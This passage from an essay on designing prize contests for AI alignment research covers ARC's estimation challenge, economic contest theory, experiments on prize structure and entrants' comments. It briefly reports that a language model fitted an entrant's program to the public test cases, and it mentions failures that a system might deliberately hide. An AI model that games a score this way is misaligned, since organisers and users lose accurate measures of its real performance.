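The organisers planned to announce the results on 1 October. They later moved the phase 2 deadline to 17 October, with another week for write-ups. In a question on the forum, an entrant gave 15 November as the date for announcing winners. By early December 2026, neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published the winners of either phase.

If ARC gives the contribution prize to programs that also come first on score, the separate prize will have changed little about who gets paid. Giving it to something like Team Puffi's mechanistic program would show that ARC was willing to pay for an idea that did badly on ARC's own metric.

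The public leaderboard is a poor guide to the final ranking. It used only 50 networks, which happened to be unusually easy, and some entrants tuned their programs to them. The organisers therefore planned to rank teams on unseen networks. After phase 1 they removed the two best scores from the leaderboard. The best was about a thousand times better than any published method could explain. jamesrahenry remarked that the organisers had removed these entries without explaining them.

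### When the score replaces the question

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had called its earlier prizes more pedagogical or less central to its research, and it hoped this contest would help with one of its core problems. But to score entries, it had to replace the problem it cares about with a much narrower one. One ARC researcher describes the full plan as watching a model's structure form during training, using that structure to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, and training the model to lower the estimate. Entrants worked on a version of the estimation step for small random networks, in which no structure has formed.

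ARC is betting that methods for random networks will lead to methods for trained ones. Its researchers thought trained networks would be harder to build a contest around, because entrants could use a lot of computation beforehand to fit a program that predicts the answers without explaining anything. That concern is reasonable, but because the contest uses random networks, even an excellent winning program may not help with the trained networks ARC ultimately wants to understand.

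The score also sometimes favoured methods other than the kind ARC wanted. ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic, but the best ones in phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the organisers then made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make mechanistic methods more competitive. In phase 2, 504aldo found that mechanistic methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200. Both results are objective, but which approach won depended largely on the organisers' choice of network.

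They also had to keep the scores valid. During the warm-up round, one entrant noticed a sudden improvement in their score and found that a language model had fitted the program to the public test cases. Another used an accounting error that roughly doubled the computing budget, then reported it and declared their top-ten score invalid. For phase 2, AIcrowd banned any calculation that its counting software could not detect.

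ARC was similarly disappointed by a measurable proxy in its own research. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) explain that "mechanistic" has only an informal definition. They had hoped to prove that some mechanistic method always beats random sampling by at least a small margin. Because people and AI systems can check precisely whether a method beats sampling, they could then have searched for methods that do and expected to find mechanistic ones.

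An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture after ARC had worked on the topic for about six months. A second problem was that sampling methods that spread their test inputs evenly often beat random sampling by the same standard without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues still consider the property a helpful target to give AI systems, but they no longer prioritize this line of research.

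The work took about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues call it a "strategic mistake", mainly because ARC could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since focused more on conceptual work. ARC ran the contest partly to find out how far language models could get on a well-defined problem, so this criticism does not apply directly to it. But if AI systems can make progress on a problem as soon as it has a clear metric, ARC has less need to pay people to work on it, and the harder task is choosing a metric that represents the real problem.

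This kind of metric also needs a known answer to compare predictions with. The organisers could score predictions because they had run each network an enormous number of times to find its average output. They would have no known answer for a failure that is too rare to appear in testing or that a system deliberately hides.

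## What contest theory predicts about effort

A potential entrant to a prize contest weighs what the work might earn against the hours it would take. Economists have modelled this choice under many payment rules. They reach different conclusions about whether a funder should pay one winner or several, mainly because they make different assumptions about how burdensome extra effort is, what entrants know about the problem, and what the funder wants.

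### One entrant's calculation

In a contest with tiers, an entrant who cares only about money can work out the expected gain from an attempt like this:

*Expected gain = (chance of each tier × its payment, added up over all tiers) − (hours × cost per hour)*

An entry collects only the payment for the highest tier it reaches.

A hypothetical entrant's time is worth $50 an hour. A quick attempt would take 20 hours, or $1,000 of their time, and a careful one would take 100 hours, or $5,000. The contest offers only a $50,000 prize for a full solution, which the quick attempt has a 0.05% chance of winning and the careful one 0.5%. The expected winnings are $25 and $250, so both attempts lose money on average.

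The funder then adds a $5,000 tier. The quick attempt has a 25% chance of reaching it, and the careful one has a 40% chance. The quick attempt now gains 25% × $5,000 + 0.05% × $50,000 − $1,000 = $275 on average. The careful one still loses $2,750 on average, because it costs five times as much and is less than twice as likely to earn the $5,000.

Finally, the funder adds a $20,000 tier between the other two. The quick attempt now has a 24% chance of winning the lowest tier, 1% the middle tier and 0.05% the highest. The careful attempt's chances are 15%, 25% and 0.5%, in the same order.

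| Payments on offer | Gain from 20 hours | Gain from 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | −$975 | −$4,750 |
| $5,000 and $50,000 | $275 | −$2,750 |
| $5,000, $20,000 and $50,000 | $425 | $1,000 |

A low tier alone gets people to enter, and higher tiers give them a reason to keep working. The $20,000 middle tier raises the return on the careful attempt's 80 extra hours from about $12 to about $57 an hour, slightly more than the entrant's time is worth. If that tier paid only $15,000, the quick attempt would still be the better choice.

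The funder could also get careful work by dropping the middle tier and raising the low tier to about $25,200, but would then pay an average of about $10,300 per careful entry instead of $6,000. With a top prize of $1 million and no other tiers, a careful attempt would break even, and the funder would pay an average of $5,000 per entry, less than with three tiers. But 199 out of 200 entrants would get nothing for 100 hours of work, and the funder would have to keep $1 million available. Solution-only prizes look cheap in theory partly because most models assume that people don't mind this kind of risk.

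The entrant's incentives also depend on how the funder pays for multiple entries. In the same 100 hours, the entrant could make five quick attempts at different ideas. If the funder paid for each one separately, the entrant would gain $2,125, more than twice the gain from one careful attempt. If the funder paid only for the entrant's best entry, roughly as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did in the ELK contest, the entrant would lose about $340 on the five attempts, assuming their chances of success are independent.

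### One prize or several

An entrant's chances in this example do not depend on anyone else's work, as under a bar rule. When a funder pays the best entries whatever their quality, each entrant also has to guess how hard the others will try. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) analyses a contest of this kind. Each entrant knows their own ability but not their rivals', and abler people find it easier to make the same progress. The funder has a fixed sum to divide, can see exactly who did best, and wants as much total effort as possible.

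The best division of the prize money depends on how quickly the cost of effort rises. The funder should offer a single prize if each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last (linear costs) or less, but several prizes may be better if each extra unit costs more (convex costs).

A second prize gives middling entrants, who would rarely come first, something realistic to work for. But the most able entrants have less reason to push for first place, because the first prize is smaller and coming second now pays something.

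In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, three people compete and the least able has twice the costs of the ablest. Scaled to a fund of $100,000 and costs of $50 to $100 per unit of work, their formulas for linear costs give these results:

| Entrant's cost per unit | Units of work for one $100,000 prize | Units of work for two $50,000 prizes |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (the ablest possible) | 1,545 | 614 |
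| $75 | 301 | 425 |
| $90 | 43 | 189 |
| Average over all possible entrants | 455 | 386 |

Splitting the fund cuts the most able entrant's effort by 60% and more than quadruples that of an entrant near the bottom. Average effort falls by about 15%, so a single prize is better. If costs rise with the square of effort instead, two prizes are better, and the best split is about 63% for first place and 37% for second.

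Convex costs seem more realistic for alignment contests. A person with a full-time job can find 20 hours over a few weekends, but another 80 might mean taking unpaid leave. Moldovanu and Sela give the example of an economist who offers $20 to the student who claps longest at the end of a course. They recommend several prizes in that case because the pain of clapping rises steeply.

Whether a second prize helps also depends on the funder's aim. Moldovanu and Sela assume the funder wants to maximise total effort, which suits an organisation that hopes many people will learn about a problem, as ARC did in 2022. A funder who wants one excellent idea should care more about the effort of the most able entrants, which a second prize reduces.

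Their model also includes an entry fee or minimum level of effort, which roughly corresponds to a bar and keeps out the least able. With linear costs, the best design is one prize and a well-chosen fee. In their example with convex costs, a single-prize contest is better for the funder without any fee, and two prizes without a fee are better still. This is some support for a low bar when costs rise steeply, but it is only one example with three entrants. Entrants in the model also know in advance whether their work will meet the minimum, which entrants to a conceptual contest usually don't.

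### Many entrants and uncertain problems

In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) include luck in their model of contests. They distinguish routine engineering jobs, where skill and effort determine the result, from two less predictable kinds of work. In trial-and-error projects, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, the goal is clear but nobody can tell which attempt will work. In "ideation" projects, such as designing a new kind of binder, entrants don't know what the sponsor will like. A conceptual problem in alignment is probably closest to an ideation project, although a proposal's correctness isn't a matter of taste.

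For both of the less predictable kinds of project, Terwiesch and Xu find that the best entry should get the whole award. They assume everyone starts with equal ability in these projects, so there are no weaker entrants for a second prize to encourage. Their result doesn't settle whether a contest that attracts both experts and newcomers should offer a second prize.

In an ideation project with *n* entrants, each person's effort is

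*(prize × return on effort × (n − 1)) ÷ (size of luck × cost of effort × n²)*

Each entrant's effort falls by 64% when a contest grows from two entrants to ten, and by 96% when it grows from two to 100, because each has less chance of winning. Total effort still rises, almost doubling between two entrants and 100. Earlier economists recommended limiting research contests, perhaps to two competitors. Terwiesch and Xu find that open entry is better if the sponsor needs only the best idea, since a larger group produces a wider variety of ideas, but not if the sponsor cares about average quality. A funder whose experts must read every entry has another reason to limit entry.

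Terwiesch and Xu also compare a fixed prize with one that grows with the value of the winning entry, such as a share of the profits. In ideation projects, the growing prize is better for the sponsor, because extra work increases both the chance of winning and the amount won. Tiers give entrants a similar incentive, but the payout rises only when an entry reaches a higher tier. The advantage shrinks in large contests, so it may have been modest in the ELK contest, which had 197 entries.

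### When nobody knows whether a solution exists

An entrant who makes no progress on an alignment problem has to consider that it may have no solution. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies contests with this kind of doubt. The funder needs one success, and each failure makes it seem less likely that success is possible.

An invented case with two entrants and a $100,000 prize illustrates their main result. Both entrants think the problem has a 50% chance of being solvable. Each has time for two attempts, and if the problem is solvable, each attempt has a 50% chance of solving it. The table shows what a second attempt is worth, before costs, to an entrant who has failed once and has not heard of any success, assuming that a rival who has also failed once will try again.

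| How the funder pays | Announces any success at once | Keeps successes secret until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the first person to succeed | $7,500 | $6,250 |
| Equal shares to everyone who succeeds | $7,500 | $10,417 |

If the funder announces successes at once, an entrant who has failed and hears nothing knows that the rival has failed too, and the chance that the problem is solvable drops to 20%. If the funder keeps successes secret, the entrant knows only about their own failure, so the chance drops only to 33%. But secrecy does not help if the first success takes the whole prize, because the rival may already have won. If successful entrants share the prize equally, a rival's success would mean that the problem is solvable and that half the prize is still available.

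If an attempt costs $10,200, a contestant who has failed once will try again when results are secret and solvers share the prize equally. When results are public and the first solver takes the whole prize, the contestant will stop, because a second attempt would be worth only $10,000 even if the rival had given up. The chance that somebody solves the problem is 47% in the secret contest and 37.5% in the public one.

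Halac and colleagues show that, within a broad class of contests, secret sharing is best if entrants who knew the problem was solvable would work for an equal share of the prize split among all of them. A public winner-take-all contest is best if they would not work even for half the prize.

ELK entrants also kept their proposals private, and several could win money for similar ideas without reducing one another's prizes. But in the model, the possibility that a rival has succeeded encourages entrants, and success means a full solution that the funder or the entrant can prove to the other. If somebody wins $5,000 for a method that handles nine counterexamples, the other entrants learn very little about whether ELK has a solution.

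The case for secrecy also seems to conflict with Delaney's proposal to pay for partial results and publish them early, but Halac and colleagues' model leaves out the main benefit Delaney expects from sharing, which is that entrants learn from each other how to solve the problem. In the model, they learn only whether it is solvable.

### Paying at milestones

*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) allows for partial progress. In its model, two people race through two stages, the first of which may be impossible. The funder can pay for finishing either stage and decides when to announce that someone has finished the first.

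News that a rival has reached the milestone encourages contestants because it shows that the first stage is possible, and discourages them because the rival is ahead. Early in a contest, when contestants mostly doubt that the goal is achievable, they work harder if somebody wins the milestone award. Near the end, they work harder if nobody has won it, because they can infer that they haven't fallen behind.

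Bimpikis and colleagues compare three designs for a two-stage contest with two entrants, all with the same expected spending. With a live leaderboard, each entrant sees the other's lack of progress as well as their own, and loses confidence faster. With a single final prize and no news along the way, entrants keep trying for longer and are more likely to finish. But one may give up without knowing that the other has completed the first stage, so the contest can take longer. In the third design, the funder says nothing until a fixed date, then announces any progress and gives an award for completing the first stage. This design is better than the leaderboard, and also better than the single prize if entrants start with little confidence and the second stage is much longer than the first.

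If only the entrant knows they have reached the milestone, the award must be large enough to make them reveal it. Otherwise they may do better by keeping quiet and letting a discouraged rival drop out. In real contests, where rivals can also copy a published method, the award may need to be even larger.

Other work supports paying before the end. *Designing Dynamic Research Contests* (Benkert and Letina, 2020) finds that the best design in its model pays every participant a constant amount in each period and awards a final prize when the funder decides to stop. This is close to Delaney's suggestion of combining prizes with grants. The design would be hard to use in an open contest, because people could sign up just to collect the regular payments. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) reports that prizes tied to events during a contest can significantly improve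 its outcome.

Bimpikis and colleagues' milestone is a stage that everyone must complete to reach the goal. The funder of a conceptual contest can't be sure that a tier is such a stage. Snyder's impossibility result on the shutdown problem is probably useful whatever the eventual solution, because it permanently rules out a combination of conditions. But a proposal that handles every listed counterexample may belong to an approach that can never work, and a prize for it could attract more people to that approach.

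### Paying for early failure

Some economists have also studied when it makes sense to pay people who fail. Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) models one employer and one worker over two periods. In each period, the worker can use a familiar method with known odds, try a new one with unknown odds, or do nothing. The employer sees only whether the worker succeeds or fails.

Suppose the familiar method works half the time and the new one probably works 10% of the time, but a success with the new method would show that it is much better than it looked. Paying for an early success would push the worker towards the familiar method. An early failure is some evidence that the worker tried the new one, because the new method fails 90% of the time and the familiar one 50%. When a new method is this risky, and requires enough effort from the worker compared with the familiar one, the best contract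 pays for an early failure and pays for an early success only if a second success follows.

Someone who does nothing will also fail, so paying for failure can attract people who don't intend to work. Manso therefore combines the payment with a larger reward for lasting success, which an idle worker would be unlikely to earn. The employer has to commit to both periods in advance. With a series of short contracts, the employer pays more and in some cases cannot get the worker to try the new method at all.

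The organisers of a one-time contest can't use a later reward to discourage idleness. A funder who runs several rounds could, if entrants trusted that the later rounds would happen.

Contest organisers can read the failed attempt, a safeguard that Manso's employer lacks. An entrant has to work on the problem to produce a new counterexample, which ARC requested from entrants with vague ELK proposals. Paying for a useful failure is therefore easier to justify than paying for failure in general.

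### How noisy judging reduces the return on effort

Most of these models assume that someone can accurately judge finished work. In Moldovanu and Sela's model, the funder ranks entrants by effort without error, and in Bimpikis and colleagues' model, the funder can verify that someone has reached a milestone. In a conceptual contest, judges may overrate a hasty proposal or misunderstand a careful one, and entrants know this when they decide how long to work.

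For the entrant choosing between a quick 20-hour attempt and a careful 100-hour one, three tiers make the careful attempt earn $4,575 more on average, before costs. The extra 80 hours of the entrant's time are worth $4,000. Suppose the judges can't tell careful work from quick work for some share of entries. For those entries, careful and quick attempts have the same chances, halfway between their usual ones.

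| Share of entries where judges can't tell the difference | Gain from 20 hours | Gain from 100 hours | Earnings per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $425 | $1,000 | $57 |
| 10% | $654 | $771 | $51 |
| 20% | $883 | $543 | $46 |
| 50% | $1,569 | −$144 | $29 |

Once the judges make this mistake with more than about 13% of entries, a quick attempt is a better choice than a careful one. It also becomes more profitable than under accurate judging, so noisy judging attracts hasty entries and discourages careful ones. The judges then have more entries to read, which may lead to further mistakes.

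Terwiesch and Xu's formula gives a similar result, since doubling the size of luck halves each person's effort. A funder can compensate by paying more for the higher tiers. In the example, a middle tier of about $21,800 would make the careful attempt worthwhile again at a 20% error rate, and about $34,300 would do so at 50%.

Mistakes by judges are worse for the funder than the luck in Terwiesch and Xu's model. In that model, an entry that wins by luck really does suit the sponsor better, which is why having many entries is so valuable. A judge's mistake doesn't make the winning entry any better, so with noisy judges, a funder who attracts more entries also gets more chances to overrate a mediocre one.

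Judges can also be too lenient. *Optimal contests*, a 2024 paper, describes a model by Letina, Liu and Netzer in which a contest gives a lenient reviewer a reason to punish people who don't put in effort. When the number of prizes is fixed, a judge who gives one to a weak entry has to take it away from a better one. If every entry that clears a set bar wins a prize, a lenient judge can pass both, and the funder pays for the extra prize.

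## What experiments on prize structure found

Contest theory gives a funder reasons both to split a prize and to keep it whole. Several economists have compared the two by offering different groups the same total sum, divided in different ways. Splitting the money tended to bring in more people, while a single large prize tended to produce more original work. None of the experiments involved a conceptual problem in alignment.

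### One prize or ten in a weekend contest

Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, describe a contest they ran in Mexico with the life sciences company Thermo Fisher Scientific. Entrants had 54 hours to design software that would give small clinics and laboratories access to expensive medical equipment. Of the 184 people who signed up, 93 entered alone and the rest formed 39 teams.

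After registration closed, the researchers randomly put half of these 132 entrants into a contest with one $15,000 prize, worth about 79% of a Mexican software developer's annual income. The other half competed for ten prizes, from $6,000 for first place down to $600 each for fifth to tenth. The judges did not know which group an entry came from.

| Outcome | One prize | Ten prizes |
|---|---|---|
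| Share of entrants who submitted something | 33% | 30% |
| Average novelty ranking, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 2.61 |
| Average overall ranking, from 1 to 5 | 2.78 | 2.43 |

If the prize rule had no effect, a gap in novelty this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The other two gaps could easily be chance. Of the five qualities the judges scored, only novelty differed significantly. Graff Zivin and Lyons had specifically expected an effect on novelty, which makes a chance result less likely, but the comparison includes only 42 submissions.

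Only 20 people in the ten-prize group submitted an entry, so half of them won money. The high chance of winning did not lead more people to finish, but nobody could have known in advance how few others would submit.

Graff Zivin and Lyons think the single prize encouraged risk-taking. If only first place pays, a competent but ordinary entry earns nothing, so an entrant loses little by trying an unusual idea. If they are right, people who are comfortable with risk might respond more strongly to the single prize. The researchers found no clear sign of that, but their sample was too small to rule it out.

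The result fits Terwiesch and Xu's conclusion that a funder should give the whole award to the best entry when a project is unpredictable. It does not fit models in which dividing the money more unequally discourages effort. Teams even seemed more likely to submit under the single prize, though the evidence is borderline.

In a survey after the contest, most entrants, including the person who won the $15,000, said they would have preferred several prizes. People with that preference might avoid a winner-take-all contest. These entrants signed up before learning how the money would be divided, so the experiment cannot show whom each rule would attract.

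### Who enters

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, studied the decision to enter a contest. They asked 69 students at Purdue University to add up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand in five-minute rounds. Before each round, students saw how well three earlier students had done on the same task, then chose between a safe $0.40 per correct answer and competing with those three for $20. In some rounds the best scorer took the whole $20, and in others all four contestants shared it in proportion to their correct answers.

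| Opponents | Entered when the winner took all | Entered when contestants shared the prize |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| A stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| A group with one outstanding performer | 7% | 51% |
| All rounds | 41% | 62% |

Sharing the prize attracted weaker students without deterring stronger ones, as the researchers' model had predicted. Those who entered performed about equally well whether or not the prize was shared. More students entered when it was shared, so contestants solved 40% more problems in total.

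This is good evidence for partial credit if a funder wants newcomers to enter. A newcomer who expects to compete with established alignment researchers is in much the same position as a student facing an outstanding performer.

But sharing the prize mostly moved effort into the contest from elsewhere. The two rules produced almost the same total output, 2,580 correct answers against 2,517, when the problems that students solved for the safe payment are included. A funder therefore gains only if the contest is a better use of people's time than what they would otherwise have done. That seems likely for a newcomer who gives up a few free weekends, and less likely for someone who already works on alignment.

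Students also entered too often. In 36% of the cases where they competed, they could have expected to earn more from the safe payment. They made the opposite mistake in only 8.5% of the cases where they stayed out. Real contests may therefore attract more people than expected winnings would suggest.

Two other experiments with measurable tasks, both mentioned by Cason and colleagues, give some support to Moldovanu and Sela's case for several prizes. In Freeman and Gelber's maze-solving contest, total performance was higher with several prizes than with one. Müller and Schotter's experiment broadly supported the theory, except that the least able participants gave up more often than predicted.

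Total output is a better measure for arithmetic problems than for ideas. Four students who each solve five arithmetic problems have done as much as one who solves twenty, but four weak proposals on the shutdown problem do not add up to a strong one.

### More ideas, but less original ones

The experiment most like an alignment contest is probably the one in *The Creativity Contest* (Bol, LaViers and Sandvik, 2021), because its judges scored ideas by opinion. The researchers invited 941 experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to suggest new "attention checks", questions that test whether someone is reading a survey carefully. Half could win a single $100 prize for the most creative idea, and half could win one of ten $10 prizes. The workers knew the prize rule before deciding whether to take part, and had a week to send in ideas.

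With ten prizes, 123 people submitted 276 ideas, compared with 105 people and 251 ideas for the single prize. But the judges rated the ideas in the ten-prize contests about 8% lower on average for novelty and creativity, and almost the same for usefulness.

Some of the drop may have come from weaker entrants joining. People also seem to have put less work into each idea. They reported thinking for about 3.5 minutes less (the average was 11 minutes) and wrote 66 fewer characters (the average was 308).

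The loss of novelty was 38% larger when Bol and colleagues compared only the 25 most novel ideas from each version of the contest than when they compared all ideas. This agrees with Moldovanu and Sela's prediction about the most able entrants, although Bol and colleagues warn that the model is hard to apply to creative work, where more effort does not reliably produce a better idea.

The researchers also varied whether workers expected to be judged by a panel of fellow workers or by people who commission surveys. Workers who expected fellow workers submitted more ideas, 308 against 219, but less useful ones. They had guessed correctly what each panel wanted, since the people who commission surveys gave usefulness about three to four times as much weight in their scores. Delaney worried that entrants to an alignment contest would learn to guess what judges like, and these workers did so for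 $100 or less. This is a problem only if the judges like the wrong things, but that is hard to rule out in a field without an agreed test for a correct answer.

### Evidence from larger contests

Even if smaller prizes lower the average quality of entries, they might improve the best one by attracting more people. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied how the number of competitors affected 9,661 software contests. More rivals gave each person less reason to work hard, but raised the chance that somebody would find an exceptional solution. The first effect was more important on predictable problems and the second on uncertain ones. Terwiesch and Xu's model gives a similar result.

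Alignment problems are uncertain, so Boudreau and colleagues' findings favour rules that bring more people in. But they studied only the number of competitors, and splitting a prize also changes what each entrant stands to win. In Bol and colleagues' experiment, offering ten prizes attracted 17% more people, but the top ideas were still less original.

Kireyev (2019), in *Markets for Ideas*, reached a more favourable conclusion about splitting the money. He studied records of 181 online contests for advertising ideas, in which nearly 9,000 people took part between 2011 and 2015. Each idea was at most 140 characters, and a person could submit up to five per contest. Kireyev used the records to model how participants decide what to submit, then simulated other prize rules.

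One contest divided $5,000 into 50 prizes of $100. In simulations of that contest, switching to a single $5,000 prize or to 100 prizes of $50 made little difference. The best result came from 180 prizes of about $28 with a limit of one per person. This brought 14–20% more entrants and 11–16% more ideas, and raised total quality by 8–11%. Total quality rose by less than the number of ideas, so the average idea got slightly worse. With 240 prizes for 254 potential entrants, almost anyone could win with a single idea, so entrants had little reason to try harder.

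Kireyev recommends offering enough prizes to reward roughly 20–30% of expected submissions. ARC rewarded about 28% of ELK proposals, but that is weak support for ARC's choice, because an ELK proposal could take weeks and the ideas Kireyev studied took much less effort. Kireyev estimates that a participant's first idea took between $0.34 and $1.95 worth of effort, so even a $28 prize was large by comparison.

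Kireyev's simulations also leave out an important drawback of small prizes, the drop in effort per idea that Bol and colleagues measured. People in the model choose how many ideas to submit, but not how long to spend on each, so the model probably makes splitting the money look better than it is.

### Pay that tolerates early failure

Splitting a prize is one way to reduce the penalty for failing. Another is to ignore early failures and pay for later success, as Manso recommended on theoretical grounds for risky new methods. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this with 379 people at a Harvard laboratory.

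Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district. The best location was near a school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so anyone who moved there was likely to lose money at first.

| How participants earned money | Share at the best location in the last round |
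|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds only | 80% |
| The same, but low early profits ended the experiment | 45% |
| The same, with $2.50 for anyone stopped early | 65% |

People who earned a share of all their profits mostly adjusted the old strategy. In the first ten rounds they tried other locations 51% of the time, compared with 82% for people whose early profits did not count. People on a fixed wage had nothing to lose by exploring, but they were less systematic. Only 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who could profit from what they learned.

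These results agree with Manso's theory, and the last two rows are especially relevant to partial credit. The threat of being stopped early made people cautious, and a $2.50 payment for failing undid more than half of the damage. However, participants could still earn more by succeeding later, so a small payment for a failed attempt might not have the same effect in a contest with a single deadline.

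Huang, Jiang and Li (2025) registered a plan, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. Their registry entry, last updated in March 2026, contains no results.

### Applying the results to alignment prizes

In the experiments that offered a single prize, the best entrant won it however good the work was, whereas a solution-only prize for an alignment problem will probably go to nobody. The finding that one large prize encourages originality therefore supports paying a lot to the best entry, but doesn't show that a funder should refuse to pay for incomplete work. To test that, a researcher would have to give people a problem that few could solve and offer some of them money only for a solution and others smaller payments for progress, which none of these experiments did.

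The tasks were also short. The students added numbers for five minutes at a time, and the Thermo Fisher contest lasted only 54 hours, over a weekend. Graff Zivin and Lyons say it is an open question whether their results apply to more complex tasks, or to longer projects in which people can learn from early failures. The risk of earning nothing might discourage people much more over several months than over a weekend.

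Most outcomes in these experiments were easier to measure than progress in alignment. The experimenters knew the right answer to every sum and the best place to sell lemonade. Judges could compare medical software with products already on the market. A proposal for eliciting latent knowledge can be highly original and completely wrong, so a rule that encourages unusual ideas helps only if the judges can tell which ones are good.

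Money probably also mattered more to the participants than it does to many alignment researchers. Mechanical Turk workers do small tasks for pay, while someone who enters an alignment contest may want feedback, a job or a chance to reduce a danger they take seriously. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a reading list from an organisation that promotes innovation prizes, lists non-financial incentives among the important drivers of performance. If these incentives matter more than money in an alignment contest, how the funder divides the prize will affect entrants less than it did in the experiments.

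## What entrants, organisers and critics said about effort and trust

Many entrants to alignment contests have explained their choices in comments under the organisers' announcements. These accounts are first-hand, but the commenters are not typical, since they were already reading AI safety forums. People who notice a prize and ignore it rarely write to say why. Winners have a reason to be gracious, and some critics were helping to run another contest or wanted to join a judging panel. A commenter on the AI Alignment Prize suggested surveying its applicants, but there is no sign that anyone did. The comments can therefore show that a prize affected someone in a certain way, but not how common that effect was.

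### Work that prizes brought about

Vanessa Kosoy, whose essay on a research agenda won money from the AI Alignment Prize, gave some of the clearest testimony that a prize led to something new. Commenting on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement of the last winners, Kosoy wrote that without the prize the essay would probably have come much later or not at all. Kosoy is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but felt that a looser essay would suit this contest. So the prize may have changed what Kosoy was willing to write down more than what Kosoy worked on. That is still useful, because other people can't criticise or build on an unpublished agenda.

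An author called porby described a larger effect in a comment on Schukraft's *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022). porby had written an essay for an earlier contest, the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, and thought it extremely unlikely that the essay would exist without a financial incentive. porby had a grant for part-time work on AI safety at the time, but the essay took time only from other business, not from the safety work. However, seeing another prize tempted porby to hold back information so that a later entry would look more original, though porby published it anyway.

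In the ELK contest, one person said that a retroactive prize made them want to try harder. They had been on the forum LessWrong for only about a month and had not expected any money. An unsuccessful entrant thanked the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and said they had learned some basics of modern machine learning, despite spending a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends. ARC wanted to teach people the problem, so this counts as a small success, though it doesn't appear in the payment record. Another reader hesitated because ARC might close the contest early. The remedy was a fixed closing date, which took almost no effort to set.

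Other commenters thought the AI Alignment Prize had mainly paid for work that was already under way. One felt that the winners were mostly people of a certain prestige who would have done the work anyway. That commenter eventually stopped thinking about the prize. Another considered writing more to win some of the money but never did.

A commenter who worked on LessWrong said that, as far as they could see, none of the winners had a full-time project outside alignment. Alexander Turner replied that at least one did. During the third round, Turner was researching molecule design and finishing coursework, and developed a prizewinning idea about side effects in five to ten spare hours a week over a few months. A second winning post took about 13 hours, five of them spent making it look nice. Turner's account shows that an amateur could win, but it is weak evidence that the prize caused the work,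 because Turner had developed the side-effects idea for a research application and then extended it for a statistics project.

### What put newcomers off

Slepnev thought participation in the AI Alignment Prize fell because the novelty wore off. One commenter guessed that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research entered early on, then lost heart because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. The commenter felt this way in the second round and would probably have given up if the prize had been the only reason to continue.

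The commenter who worked on LessWrong had not entered because a winning entry seemed likely to take about a month. At $50 an hour, a month of full-time work is worth about $8,000, more than the largest prize. The commenter suggested smaller prizes for good efforts that did not succeed. A $1,000 award might persuade someone with a few free evenings to try, but it would not pay for a month of work.

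Slepnev went further and concluded that the money would be better spent on bringing more people into the field than on a prize for the best work, and that "beginners need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes". This is only partly an argument for tiers. Slepnev had in mind something like a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. In a tiered contest, a beginner still has to finish an entry and wait for the judges. ARC's quick replies to rough ELK outlines came closer to a gradual reward, although they took up an expert's time. Several commenters pointed out that mentoring has the same difficulty, because most people who can mentor newcomers already do.

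Another commenter proposed two prizes. A conventional, prestigious one would draw attention to the field. The other would run continuously and pay out as soon as an entry reached a subjective threshold, after deducting any salary, grants or other prizes the winner had already received for the work. Somebody with a $4,000 grant would receive $1,000 for an entry worth $5,000. The deduction would direct money towards people who lack funding, but it would also reduce the reward for anyone who got a grant first, and the funder would have to ask about every winner's finances.

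### How long a funder has to keep paying

One reply defended giving the early prizes to established researchers. The commenter conceded that this alone wasted money, but said the purpose was to change what people expected. If a few exceptional people produce most of the valuable research, some of them may need to see a steady supply of prize money before they put in the effort to learn the field. The commenter thought this could easily take longer than the year or so that the AI Alignment Prize had lasted, and therefore wanted funders to promise at the start to keep paying, so that people would begin work on ideas that take six months to develop. The commenter admitted that this promise would be expensive "in terms of both money and trust".

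At least two readers had been planning for later rounds. One had missed the last deadline with an unfinished entry and was looking forward to the next round. The other, a PhD student, had hoped to have more worth writing up in later years and thought some recognition and a little prize money would help them finish it. Manso's model of early failure likewise requires the employer to commit in advance.

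Slepnev, who had suggested closing the contest, expected a longer run to make things worse. Fewer entries would lower the contest's prestige, which would reduce entries further. Slepnev also found it no fun to work on a project that wasn't growing. A commenter objected that each entrant's chance of winning rises as others leave, so the number of entries should level off above zero, and that the organisers could stop if a round produced nothing good. Four rounds in about a year are too few to settle this. Organisers' morale does matter, though, because a prize that promises to pay for several years needs someone to keep reading the entries.

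### Two ways to lose entrants' trust

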